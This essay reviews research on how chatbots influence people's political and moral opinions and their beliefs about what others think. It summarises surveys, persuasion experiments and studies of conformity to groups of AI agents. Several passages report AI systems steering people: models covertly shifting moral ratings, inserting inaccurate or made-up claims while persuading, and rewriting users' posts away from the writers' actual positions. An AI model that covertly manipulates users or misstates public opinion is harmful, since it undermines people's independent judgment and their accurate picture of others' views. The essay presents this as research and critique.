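The most detailed figures on people asking chatbots political questions come from Britain. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and their co-workers surveyed 2,499 eligible voters just after the July 2024 general election. They reported that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had sought political information from a chatbot (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*).

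They describe this information as relevant to people's electoral choice, but the question was broader. It covered any "UK current affairs or political issues" over four weeks, so someone who had asked a chatbot about a train strike would count. On another question, about where people had found out about politics, only 9% picked chatbots and 54% picked television. Chatbot use has probably grown since then, as it has in the United States, but none of these surveys shows how often people ask chatbots moral questions.

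### What people learned from political research

Luettgau and colleagues also ran experiments on whether chatbots leave people better or worse informed. In the first, 1,147 UK residents rated their agreement with 16 statements, half of them false, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. They then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or a search engine, and rated the statements again.

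Doing research made participants believe true statements more and false ones less, and the improvement was nearly the same with either method. In further tests with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to flatter users or argue for one side made no detectable difference, though experiments designed to study persuasion provide better evidence on that point.

The researchers decided beforehand to treat a difference between −0.05 and 0.05 on their statistical scale as practically zero. They estimated the difference between chatbots and search at 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The interval extends past both limits, so the data can't rule out a small advantage for either method.

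The experiment also didn't measure what participants thought other people believed. A chatbot could explain immigration statistics correctly but exaggerate how many people want less immigration. Finding no difference between the chatbot and a search engine also doesn't mean the chatbot had no effect, since participants in both groups moved toward progressive positions on the topics they researched.

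Luettgau and colleagues found no sign that research changed "extremism", but they counted only people whose opinions crossed the midpoint of the scale. They would not have counted someone who went from mildly to fiercely opposing immigration, although that change could well make a person less tolerant of dissenters.

### Where people think the answers come from

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what a chatbot does when it answers a question. Punya Mishra's *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a reanalysis of their data, reports that 45% thought a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database. Only 28% chose the description the survey treated as correct, that it guesses the next words based on patterns it has learned. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human writes each answer. Regular users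 did no better than everyone else.

People who think of a chatbot as a database may assume it has retrieved a poll, which gives them a reason to read "most people" as a summary of public opinion. Those who think it follows a script might take the phrase as the company's own view. Many chatbots now search the web and may find a poll, so the database view is partly right. But a user who assumes that this always happens will trust an improvised claim as much as a researched one.

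A multiple-choice question can also suggest theories to people who had never thought about the matter. In *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) instead used focus groups to explore people's folk theories, their informal explanations of how a technology works. Participants had theories about where chatbots get their knowledge, how they work, what they are like, and what users should expect from them.

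Participants built these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own conversations with chatbots, and comparing chatbots to familiar objects. The theories shaped how they used chatbots. For example, someone who thinks "machine learning" means learning from everybody might treat a chatbot's opinion as everybody's.

Other interviews suggest that people also consider who controls the content. Jung, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do we trust ChatGPT as much as Google Search and Wikipedia*, found that trust in an online source depended mainly on perceived gatekeeping and on how complete the information seemed. Not all participants trusted ChatGPT as much as the two older sources. With only 14 participants, the study can show that some people think this way but not how common it is.

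### Neutral, and seldom checked

People who think a chatbot is politically neutral have less reason to discount what it tells them about the public. In the UK survey, 62% of those who had used chatbots for political information considered them politically neutral, and 87% found them accurate. These people had chosen to ask a chatbot about politics, so they probably trusted chatbots more than the average voter did.

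*Where Information Comes From*, a report by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), gives a better idea of what people mean by neutrality. CNTI's researchers interviewed people in the United States and India who follow the news and use chatbots at least weekly. Many of the Indian interviewees saw chatbots as neutral aggregators, and one called them "nothing but a library". An American interviewee said chatbots "don't have an opinion". Others worried about bias, and the interviews can't show which attitude is more common.

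A library is closer to a summary of public opinion than to one more person's opinion. Still, a user can think a chatbot is neutral without thinking it knows what the public believes. None of these surveys asked people directly what they think a chatbot bases a phrase like "most people" on.

Most of the interviewees treated links to sources as proof of accuracy, and few opened them every time. They tended to check an answer when the stakes were high or when it contradicted what they already believed. If users generally behave this way, someone who condemns animal testing will accept a chatbot's claim that most people condemn it, while someone who defends animal testing will look for a poll to check the claim.

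People who checked answers most often asked a second chatbot, which helps little if both make the same mistake. Asking for sources also seems to be rare. Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Users’ Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT’s Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*, had 937 US adults question ChatGPT in November 2024 about topics such as immigration and artificial sweeteners. Of the 747 whose conversations they could analyze, 7.2% asked for references. In at least one conversation, ChatGPT described American opinion on immigration as "notably divided, often along partisan lines".

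Participants also preferred answers with simpler reasoning, even though answers with more complex reasoning were associated with more positive attitudes toward the issue afterward. People's impressions of an answer may therefore be a poor guide to its influence on them. This is a reason for caution about the UK survey's finding that about half of those who had used chatbots for political information thought chatbots had influenced their perspective.

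### Posts that AI has rewritten

People also learn what others think from social media posts, some of which may have been written or edited with AI tools. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues studied how such tools change the opinions in a post. They had nine language models draft or improve posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the original voice and meaning. They scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor) by comparing it with human-written texts whose position they knew.

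The models shifted the posts in broadly similar directions, toward positions including support for gun control, marijuana legalization and feminism, and away from others including support for atheism and the death penalty, according to a summary by the same team, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026). A model's own stated opinion predicted the direction of its edits only moderately well (a correlation of 0.41). On atheism, the models' stated opinions were favorable, but their edits tended to make other people's posts less favorable. Audits of a model's stated opinions could therefore miss how it edits other people's posts.

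In their main analysis, Tsirtsis and colleagues excluded rewrites that reversed a post's position, because users would be unlikely to publish them. A reader who counted supporters and opponents in the remaining posts would get the right totals, but could misjudge how strongly each side felt. For instance, one model made most posts about feminism more favorable to it, so critics would seem milder and supporters more enthusiastic than they were.

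The researchers then used a mathematical model to study how opinions change when people respond to edited posts. At each step, a person's opinion becomes a weighted average of their original opinion and the opinions they perceive in the people they follow. The AI tool moves each post part of the way toward a fixed position, which has an effect like following one extra, invisible person whose opinion never changes.

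In an invented example, the average opinion starts at 0.5, everyone has equal influence, and the tool moves each post a tenth of the way toward 0.8. The first round of editing raises the average opinion that people perceive by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.03. Suppose people give their original opinion a weight of 0.3 and what they perceive a weight of 0.7. They move toward the edited posts, and the tool then edits their new, more favorable posts. The average opinion *x* settles where

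*x* = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × (0.9*x* + 0.1 × 0.8),

or at about 0.557. The final shift of 0.057 is nearly twice the initial bias. In simulations on real Twitter connections, with 60% of users adopting the tool, the shift was up to 8.9 times the initial bias.

This amplification depends on people being easily swayed. In Deutchman and co-workers' experiments, people's moral judgments moved much less than their estimates of others' approval. If people in the example give what they perceive a weight of only 0.2, their average opinion rises to just 0.507, but the average post they read still expresses an opinion of 0.537. They would overestimate one another's support even though hardly anyone had changed their mind, which is pluralistic ignorance. Both calculations assume that readers take posts at face value, which the study did not test on human readers.

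A platform can also influence what users see through the instructions it gives a model. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated a feature on X that has the chatbot Grok explain posts, and tested it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's comments supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. The imbalance was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed one instruction to challenge mainstream narratives.

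Rewritten posts could also end up in the training text of later chatbots. If those posts make critics of feminism sound milder, a later model may underestimate how strongly the critics object, describe the public as more united than it is, and edit new posts accordingly. Tsirtsis and colleagues did not test this feedback loop, and anonymous polls in the training text would weaken it. LinkedIn has since discontinued its tool for improving posts, which was a prominent example of such rewriting.

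AI writing tools may also make people friendlier to one another. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) describes earlier research in which suggested replies increased people's trust in their conversation partners, perhaps because the suggestions used more positive language. A tool could therefore improve how people treat each other even if it distorts their sense of what others believe.

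No published study appears to have measured whether months of chatbot use change people's perceived norms. Comparing users with non-users would not settle the question, because the two groups differ in age. In the Pew survey, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 and older, and these age groups probably have different ideas about public opinion regardless of chatbot use. Researchers would need to ask the same people to estimate public opinion twice, months apart, preferably with a randomly chosen group giving up chatbots in between.

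## Experiments on moral and political persuasion by a single chatbot

An experiment can show whether a chatbot has influenced people, while a survey can only record whether they think it has. Most of the relevant experiments measure people's opinions before and after a conversation, or compare people who received different advice. They provide good evidence that a single chatbot can change moral and political opinions, which is part of the third step of the chain. Almost none of them measured what participants think other people believe.

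An early example is *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl. They gave 767 participants versions of the trolley problem, in which sacrificing one person would save five others from a runaway trolley. Participants read advice from ChatGPT for or against the sacrifice, and their judgments tended to follow it. Yet 80% said they would have given the same answer without the advice.

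Many of those people may have been right. Advice that changes one answer in five will noticeably shift the average, even though the other 80% of answers stay the same. The figure alone therefore doesn't prove that people overlook a chatbot's influence. The study also provides little evidence about ordinary use, because few people ever face a trolley dilemma.

### Advice about everyday dilemmas

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used more familiar dilemmas. In one, someone promises to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. In the first of three studies, 189 people in the UK answered six such dilemmas on a 100-point slider between a selfish and an altruistic option. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a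 man with a PhD in philosophy.

Participants who read selfish advice answered 13 to 15 points more selfishly than those who read altruistic advice. They rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT (58 against 51 out of 100), but the two supposed advisers were about equally persuasive. However, the paper's figures imply that the advisers' effects differed by 2 points, with a 95% interval of about 11 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

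In the second study, 490 people tested "AdviceAI", which was really GPT-4o. It gave half of them useful advice, while the researchers had told it to give the other half advice that only looked useful. It advised one of the latter, who had lazy teammates, to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy at least three kinds of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the quality of the useful version at 38 and the other at −33.

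Everyone then received a sensible-sounding paragraph about the laptop or a used car, taken from the first study. Their answers changed by an average of 18.5 points, counting movement in either direction, and the chatbot's record had no detectable effect on how much they followed its advice. If consensus statements work the same way, a user who has noticed a chatbot producing nonsense may still accept its next statement about what most people think.

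### Deference and persuasion by argument

People defer when they accept a claim because of who made it, and are persuaded by argument when they judge the reasons for it to be good. A user who decides that animal testing is wrong because a chatbot said so has deferred. If the chatbot described the tests and the user judged them cruel, the user was persuaded by argument. The two can also occur together, as when a friend's reasons seem good and the friend is usually right. Many philosophers object to deference on moral questions, partly because someone who merely defers doesn't understand why an act is wrong.

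In their third study, Landes and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the reasons given for it. After a few exchanges with the useful version of AdviceAI, 663 participants received a recommendation to take the selfish option. One group read the original reasons for it. Another read the recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral description of the dilemma to keep the length equal. A third group read absurd reasons, including a warning that laptops can become sentient and feel undervalued at $200.

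The recommendation without reasons moved answers 6.9 points toward the selfish option. Adding good reasons made no significant difference, and adding absurd reasons moved answers 6.9 points in the opposite direction. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a chatbot's moral advice as long as it seems good enough, and stop when they see an obvious sign that something is wrong. They had not predicted that absurd reasons would backfire, so that result needs to be replicated. In a 2026 study, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl also found that a short justification did not make ChatGPT's advice about one sacrificial dilemma more persuasive.

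Good reasons may still have helped a little. Judging by the paper's averages, the group with good reasons moved roughly 10 points, about 3 more than the group without them, though that difference could be due to chance. The bare recommendation may also have prompted some participants to think of reasons themselves. The description that followed it ended with the $300 offer, the main argument for the selfish option. Even so, the results are hard to explain if people change their minds only when a chatbot gives them a good argument.

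A user who hears from a chatbot that most people object to animal testing may defer in two ways. The user first has to trust the chatbot about public opinion. This is a factual matter, so it is sensible to rely on a well-informed source. To conclude that the testing is wrong, the user must then defer to the majority about morality, and this second kind of deference worries philosophers. The experiments by Landes and colleagues test neither kind directly, because the chatbot recommended an action in its own voice. They do suggest that users will seldom demand evidence for a plausible claim, and a claim about what most people think rarely sounds as absurd as the claim that a laptop is sentient.

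### Moral ratings two weeks later

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked whether changes in moral judgment last. Their final sample was 53 people recruited through the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a scale from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). They also rated how much punishment the person responsible deserved.

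After rating each act, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating without saying so. For the other four, it chatted about a neutral topic such as cats and dogs. Participants then rated the act again, and 47 of them rated the acts a third time about two weeks later.

The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. The table shows the average immorality ratings. Only 26 of the 47 people who completed the follow-up had received arguments for strictness.

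| Conversation | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral topic | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The ratings moved in the directions the chatbot wanted, but high ratings tend to fall and low ratings tend to rise even if nothing happens in between. A very high first rating is often partly an accident, perhaps because the person misread the question or was in a bad mood, and the accident is unlikely to recur. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If *r* is the correlation between first and second ratings, and both have the same average and spread, then

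expected second rating = average + *r* × (first rating − average).

The average rating was 5.58, so regression to the mean alone would produce the whole immediate fall from 7.48 to 6.98 if the correlation between the two ratings (*r*) were about 0.74, which is plausible for a single question. It would produce the whole rise from 3.19 to 4.44 only if the correlation were below 0.5, which is low for two ratings a few minutes apart. The average for the neutral conversations can't show how much of either change is due to regression, because it combines high and low ratings, which regress in opposite directions.

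To check for this problem, Teng and colleagues divided the acts from the neutral conversations into those with high and low first ratings. Right after the conversation, the ratings in neither set had changed significantly, and the ratings that the chatbot had tried to change had moved significantly more (*p* = 0.045 for leniency and 0.008 for strictness). This is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect, especially for strictness. However, someone who had spent five minutes talking about cats and dogs could repeat the rating they remembered, while someone who had discussed the act had reason to reconsider it. A conversation about the same act with a chatbot that favored neither side would have been a better comparison.

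The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. By the two-week follow-up, the high ratings from the neutral conversations had also fallen significantly, as regression to the mean predicts, so some of the leniency at two weeks would have appeared without any persuasion. The ratings that the chatbot had lowered did not fall significantly further, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that the persuasion had lasted. To estimate how much of the leniency came from persuasion, they would need to compare the total change since the first rating in the two sets of high ratings, but they don't report that comparison. Choosing the direction of persuasion at random, whatever the first rating, would have avoided the problem.

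The paper's abstract also differs from its results. According to the abstract, the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, reaching as much as 2.069 standard deviations. The text gives the same effect as 2.269 and reports no significant difference between ratings right after the conversation and two weeks later. Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants were unaware of the influence. This evidence is indirect, and asking participants whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds would have been a better test.

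The punishment ratings matter here because they are closer than the moral ratings to how people treat others. According to the abstract, the effects did not extend to punishment, but the results in the text are more mixed. An overall index showed a modest effect right after the conversation, but the effect was gone at the two-week follow-up. When the chatbot argued for strictness, punishment ratings were significantly above their starting level only at the follow-up (4.25, up from 3.23). When it argued for leniency, they did not change significantly.

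These results fit the idea that people can revise a moral judgment without changing how they would treat the person they judged. But the study had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate effect on punishment. As in the experiments by Panizza and co-workers, participants judged wrongdoers rather than dissenters.

### Political persuasion and piles of facts

There is far more data on political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults each talk with one of 19 models. The conversations covered 707 issues and were mostly about British politics. The models argued for an assigned position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers also randomly varied the models' instructions.

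Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a control group, while models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. Some techniques from psychology, such as appealing to the listener's own moral values, worked less well than telling the model only to be persuasive. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The instruction to use facts also made the models less accurate. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under this instruction and fewer than 10 under the other instructions, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. Telling a version of Llama to make up information made it slightly less accurate but no more persuasive.

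A claim such as "most British people support this" is also checkable. A model that makes many factual claims may well include some about public opinion, and so incidentally change a perceived norm. The main analysis counts all checkable claims together, so it doesn't show how many were about what people believe or how accurate those claims were.

Later research supports the idea that models persuade partly by writing more. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and wrote an average of 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54. In a second study, the debaters returned after coaching, and the researchers limited one group of models to human length and speed. The limited models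 were no more persuasive than the debaters.

But more facts don't always help. In an experiment on immigration and the minimum wage, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave four models the same instruction to use information. It made little difference overall, but it reduced GPT-4.1's effect on the share of people who took the chatbot's side from 17 to 13 percentage points. So the instruction may work better with some models than others.

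All these figures describe models instructed to persuade, usually over several minutes. A consensus statement is one short sentence, often from a chatbot with no such instructions, so its effect on the user's own opinion is probably much smaller. Hackenburg and colleagues found that reading a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, but 200 words is enough for several arguments.

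### Detail and confidence in short answers

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied answers closer in length to a chatbot's remark about animal testing. They asked 304 US adults to judge 24 statements each, half of them factual claims and half opinions from an online debating forum. Participants rated each statement on a slider from 0 (certainly false, or complete disagreement) to 100, read an AI response, and then rated the statement again. They could not choose 50, so they had to take a side.

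The less detailed responses cited one source and one key fact, while the more detailed ones cited at least two of each and included statistics. The tone of the responses was hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral or emphatic ("undoubtedly").

The researchers measured both whether people changed sides and how far they moved toward the AI's position. Suppose the AI opposes animal testing, and a user's agreement that such testing is wrong rises from 70 to 85. The user has moved 15 points toward the AI without changing sides. A user who goes from 45 to 55 has moved only 10 points but has changed sides.

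A neutral tone moved beliefs furthest, by an average of 15.6 points, compared with 13.2 for an emphatic tone and 10.6 for a hedged one. Only the neutral tone led significantly more people to change sides than the hedged tone did. More detailed answers also had a larger effect. The paper gives the same average movement, 11.6 points, for both levels of detail, which must be an error, because the average across all responses was about 13. If 11.6 is correct for the less detailed answers, the more detailed ones moved beliefs by about 14.7 points.

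"Most people think it is wrong" has the neutral tone that worked best here, but little detail. Citing a survey and a percentage would tell the user more, and these results suggest it would also be more persuasive. That is good if the survey is real, but if the chatbot made it up, the extra detail makes the mistake more harmful.

The opinion statements are more relevant to moral questions than the factual ones. The AI took the participant's side on opinion statements half the time. After reading its response, participants agreed with it 65% of the time, and their beliefs moved toward its position by an average of 10.9 points, compared with 15.4 points for factual statements.

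Across both kinds of statement, people who already agreed with the AI became more certain in 29% of cases. An experiment that counted only changes of side would miss this increase in certainty. In about 10% of cases, participants misidentified the side the AI had taken. Some users may also misremember which view a chatbot described as the majority's, particularly if it listed arguments for the other side too.

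### One test of citing other people's agreement

None of the comparisons so far isolates the effect of a claim about majority opinion. The closest to a test appears to be in a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, who compared eight sets of instructions. In the set called "Norms", they told the model to show that other people agreed with the position, especially people similar or important to the participant.

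The Norms instruction had a modest effect at best. Apart from the instruction to use facts, the most successful strategy was 1.37 points more persuasive than simply telling the model to be persuasive, so the Norms instruction added at most that much and may have done worse than the plain instruction.

This comparison probably understates what citing agreement can do, because models trying to persuade often mention other people's support anyway. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues found such appeals in 59% of the persuasive responses they examined. If the same share of conversations under the plain instruction included an appeal, and every conversation under the Norms instruction did, only 41% of the Norms group would have heard an appeal that they wouldn't have heard otherwise. If the instructions differed in no other way, an average difference of 1.37 points would then mean an effect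 of about 3.3 points (1.37 / 0.41) on each of those participants.

But the instructions differed in other ways too. A model that spends the conversation on who agrees has less room for facts, and facts usually persuaded better. The models also had to argue for whatever position the researchers assigned, popular or not, so some participants probably heard that an unpopular view had wide support and didn't believe it. A clean test would show two groups the same answer but add a sentence for one group about what most people think.

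Even a precise estimate for the Norms instruction would measure only how much participants' own opinions changed. The researchers did not report whether participants thought afterward that more people agreed with the position. If the instruction had little effect on opinions, participants may have disbelieved the claims about other people, or believed them without being swayed. A chatbot would pose little risk to tolerance if it failed to convince anyone of a consensus, but if it succeeded, it could affect how people treat dissenters even without changing their own views.

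### Changed opinions, perceived norms and tolerance

People's opinions and their perceptions of the norm can change separately. Suppose a chatbot describes how animal testing works and persuades two users that it is wrong. One thinks that anyone who knew these facts would agree, and that most people probably do. The other thinks that hardly anyone knows the facts, and now feels part of a small minority. They would give the same answer to a question about animal testing, but very different estimates of how many people agree with them. Perceived norms can also change with little effect on opinions, as in the experiments by Deutchman and co-workers.

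Some experiments do ask participants what other people believe. *Just the Facts* (2026), in which people discussed their conspiracy beliefs with GPT-5.2, asked participants beforehand whether their friends and family shared the belief. The purpose was to see whether the chatbot's effect depended on the answer, not whether the chatbot changed what participants thought their friends and family believed. *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change* (2026) measured perceived norms about donating after the treatment, but its participants talked with a group of chatbots rather than a single one.

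A changed opinion also does not show that someone has become less tolerant. People who change sides now disagree with a different group of people. In the 2026 experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and co-workers, 48% of participants who had initially opposed a position supported it after talking with a model. If a user stops defending animal testing and condemns it, the people who still defend it are former allies and perhaps friends. Staying on good terms with them is easier than befriending a stranger with the same opinion, so it would be weak evidence of tolerance. To measure a change in tolerance, researchers would have to ask users about their attitudes toward both defenders and opponents of animal testing, before and after the conversation.

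Smaller changes in opinion also have an unclear effect on tolerance. A user who moves from firmly to mildly defending the testing has come closer to the other side and may find its members more reasonable, but a user who already condemned the testing and becomes more certain may find its defenders less reasonable. Persuasion experiments average the opinion changes of both kinds of user, so a large effect on opinions could accompany more tolerance, less tolerance or no change. Finding out which requires experiments that measure attitudes toward opponents after people talk with a chatbot.

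## Experiments in which several artificial agents form a majority

Several AI agents in one conversation can form a majority that a dissenting user has to disagree with directly, whereas a single chatbot can only tell its user that a majority exists. Most experiments on such groups are small. They mainly test whether the agents change the opinions people express, which is part of the third step of the chain. One also measured perceived norms, but none appears to have measured how people treat dissenters.

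Groups like this already exist outside the laboratory. *When Nobody Around Is Real* (Yu, Wu and Lan, 2026) examines Social.AI, an app that simulates a social network in which AI agents take the place of the other members.

### Two reasons to follow a group

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed students a line and asked which of three others matched it in length. People working alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. But in the experiment, each participant sat with a group of actors, who all gave the same wrong answer aloud on 12 of the 18 rounds. The 123 participants went along with the actors in 36.8% of their answers on those rounds, although about a quarter of the participants never did.

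One actor giving the wrong answer had hardly any effect, but two led participants to err 13.6% of the time and three 31.8%. Adding more made little further difference. Unanimity mattered more than the size of the majority. If just one other person in the group gave the right answer, participants made only about a quarter as many mistakes.

In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons for conforming. Under informational influence, a person treats other people's answers as evidence, reasoning, for instance, that six people can't all have misread the line. Under normative influence, a person goes along because they want other people's approval. When Asch let participants write their answers instead of saying them aloud, they made roughly two-thirds fewer mistakes, so much of the conformity in his experiments was probably normative.

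AI agents could exert either kind of influence, but their agreement is often poor evidence. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* that anyone can run several agents on the same data, so the number that agree has no bearing on whether they are right. Suppose a user has no idea whether a statement is true, and three advisers who are each right 70% of the time all call it true. If the advisers err independently, the probability that the statement is true is 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³), or about 93%. If they are three copies of one model and always give the same answer, the probability is 70%, the same as with one adviser.

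### Following bots on facts and on policy

*Social Conformity to Bots* (2026) reports an experiment modeled on Asch's. In the summer of 2022, 72 participants at Heidelberg University, mostly students, took a computer quiz with 23 general-knowledge questions and six statements about economic policy. They first answered everything alone, in what the researchers presented as a practice round. The researchers then told the participants they would play with bots, and the participants answered again after seeing the answers of three bots with nicknames and AI-generated faces. The bots agreed with one another on 20 of the factual questions and on all the policy statements.

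For the factual questions, the researchers measured conformity as the share of possible switches to the bots' answer that a participant made, minus the share of possible switches away from it. The average was 63.4%, much higher than Asch's figure, but Asch's participants could see the right answer, while someone who doesn't know the location of the Cape of Good Hope has good reason to copy. Participants who had done worse in the practice round conformed more.

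The formula for opinions measures how far a participant moved toward the bots as a share of the distance between them:

conformity = (second answer − first answer) / (bots' answer − first answer).

Suppose that, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), a student answers 4 to a statement about taxes, the bots answer 2, and the student then changes to 3. The student's conformity is (3 − 4) / (2 − 4) = 0.5. A student who stays at 4 scores 0, and one who moves to 5 scores −0.5. The researchers applied the formula to each participant's combined score on the six statements, and the average was 22.9%. If the bots were two steps away on every statement, that average would mean a move of just under half a step per statement.

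The bots took the opposing side for some participants and a more extreme version of the participant's own side for others, such as "strongly agree" for someone who had agreed. Conformity did not differ reliably between the two conditions.

The experiment had no group that answered twice without bots, so it can't show how much answers change on their own. This matters less for the factual questions, because random changes lower the average score. Someone who guessed at random among the five options both times would switch to the bots' answer a fifth of the time and away from it four fifths of the time, for a score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6.

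On the policy statements, regression to the mean can increase the measured movement toward the bots. Someone who strongly agrees at first and merely agrees later has moved halfway toward bots that answered "neither agree nor disagree". But if this drift toward the middle explained the whole result, participants whose bots were more extreme than they were should have moved away from the bots. The similar results in the two versions are only weak evidence against that explanation, because each version included only some of the 72 participants.

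Participants also had 20 seconds per question in the first round but only 10 in the second. Having less time to recall a fact or think about a policy makes copying more attractive. A group without bots would not reveal this effect, so the researchers would also have had to vary the time given to people with bots. Participants' earnings depended mainly on their accuracy in the second round, which gave them a reason to accept help with the facts.

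These bots displayed scripted or calculated answers, gave no reasons and could not reply. The paper suggests that modern AI systems might have more influence. They might also have less influence on some questions, since a user who can ask for reasons may find the reasons unconvincing.

### More pressure, but not more evidence

Song and colleagues tested whether conversational agents have more influence in a group than alone. They assigned participants to talk with one, three or five agents, with about 30 people in each condition. The topics were whether self-driving cars should be allowed on public roads and whether violent video games promote violence. The agents supported the participant's view on one topic and opposed it on the other. A single agent presented the same arguments that the agents in a group divided among themselves.

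On a six-point scale, participants facing three agents that disagreed with them moved 0.51 points toward the agents' position, while those facing one moved 0.16 points away. Five agents were not significantly more persuasive than one. When the agents agreed with the participants, opinions became more extreme by 0.25 points with one agent, 0.13 with three and 0.58 with five, but the result for one agent did not differ significantly from the other two. The effect did not increase steadily with the number of agents.

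Song and colleagues suggest that participants resisted because five opponents seemed to threaten their freedom to decide. That is possible, but the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and an irregular pattern can easily arise by chance in groups of 30.

Participants also rated how much pressure they felt to agree with the agents. On self-driving cars, the average was 3.83 out of 7 with five agents, slightly below the midpoint, and 3.13 with one. The five-agent group was nearly seven years younger on average, and within that group younger participants felt more pressure, by about 0.035 points per year of age. If that relationship held generally, age would account for roughly a third of the difference in ratings.

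Ratings of informational influence did not differ significantly. Song and colleagues conclude that several agents create pressure without making their shared opinion seem more accurate, perhaps because people assume that all the agents run on the same system. But for one of the ratings, participants were asked only whether the agents' opinion had influenced their decision. Someone who gave in to pressure could also say yes, so the answer does not show whether participants treated the agents' opinion as evidence.

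The Heidelberg results are some evidence of informational influence. Participants who did poorly on the factual questions conformed more on policy too, as one would expect if uncertain people looked to the bots for guidance. The instructions had described the bots as having the decision-making abilities of average people, so some participants may have treated their answers as a small sample of public opinion. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which concerns advice from several AIs, describes earlier findings on conformity to artificial agents as mixed and calls for direct tests of whether agreement among the agents makes people think an answer is correct.

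### What people say and what they think

Normative influence can change what people say without changing what they believe. Psychologists call a change in what people say public compliance and a change in what they believe private acceptance. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that majorities mainly produce compliance, while minorities change private judgments more than public behavior. If so, a person who defends animal testing in front of opponents may persuade some of them without knowing it.

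Cleone Mitsui and Yuta Kawamura of Osaka Metropolitan University provide the clearest evidence that people change what they say to AI agents. *People shift their political opinions to match the room* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments in which the two researchers randomly assigned people to group chats with AI agents that played liberal or conservative coworkers. *Chat de groupe* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026), a French news article, adds that the 360 participants were American and knew from the start that the coworkers were artificial. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company, and three coworkers asked for their opinions on guns, immigration, abortion, compulsory childhood vaccination and teaching about gender in elementary schools.

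GPT-5.2 then rated the position each participant had expressed, from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). The average was +0.21 in conservative chats and −0.56 in liberal ones. In the second experiment, which took participants' own ideology into account, the averages were +0.12 and −0.38, a gap of an eighth of the scale. People still mostly kept to their own politics. Ideology explained 22% of the differences between participants, and the kind of chat explained 4%.

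Participants wrote the rated messages in front of the coworkers, so the ratings can't show whether anyone's private opinion changed. Participants were also playing a new employee, who might reasonably avoid an argument about abortion in the first week, and some may have written what they thought such a person would write. The ratings may also be biased, because GPT-5.2 had the whole exchange as input. If the coworkers' messages affected how it rated vague replies, the chats would seem more influential than they were.

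Song and colleagues surveyed participants' opinions before and after the conversations, which is closer to a private measure. The shift toward the position of three agents who disagreed with the participant therefore suggests that some people changed their minds, or at least that the change went beyond what they said in the chat. However, participants had just answered questions about how much the agents had influenced them, and some may have adjusted their final answers to match.

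*Believed but Not Said* uses a more direct method, though on AI agents rather than people. It compares each agent's public position with its private answer after every round of discussion. When one agent kept repeating a false claim, the others often adopted it privately but rarely endorsed it in public, which is the reverse of compliance. This result may not apply to people, but asking human participants for both a public and a private answer would distinguish public from private change.

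### The group's norm and its dissenters

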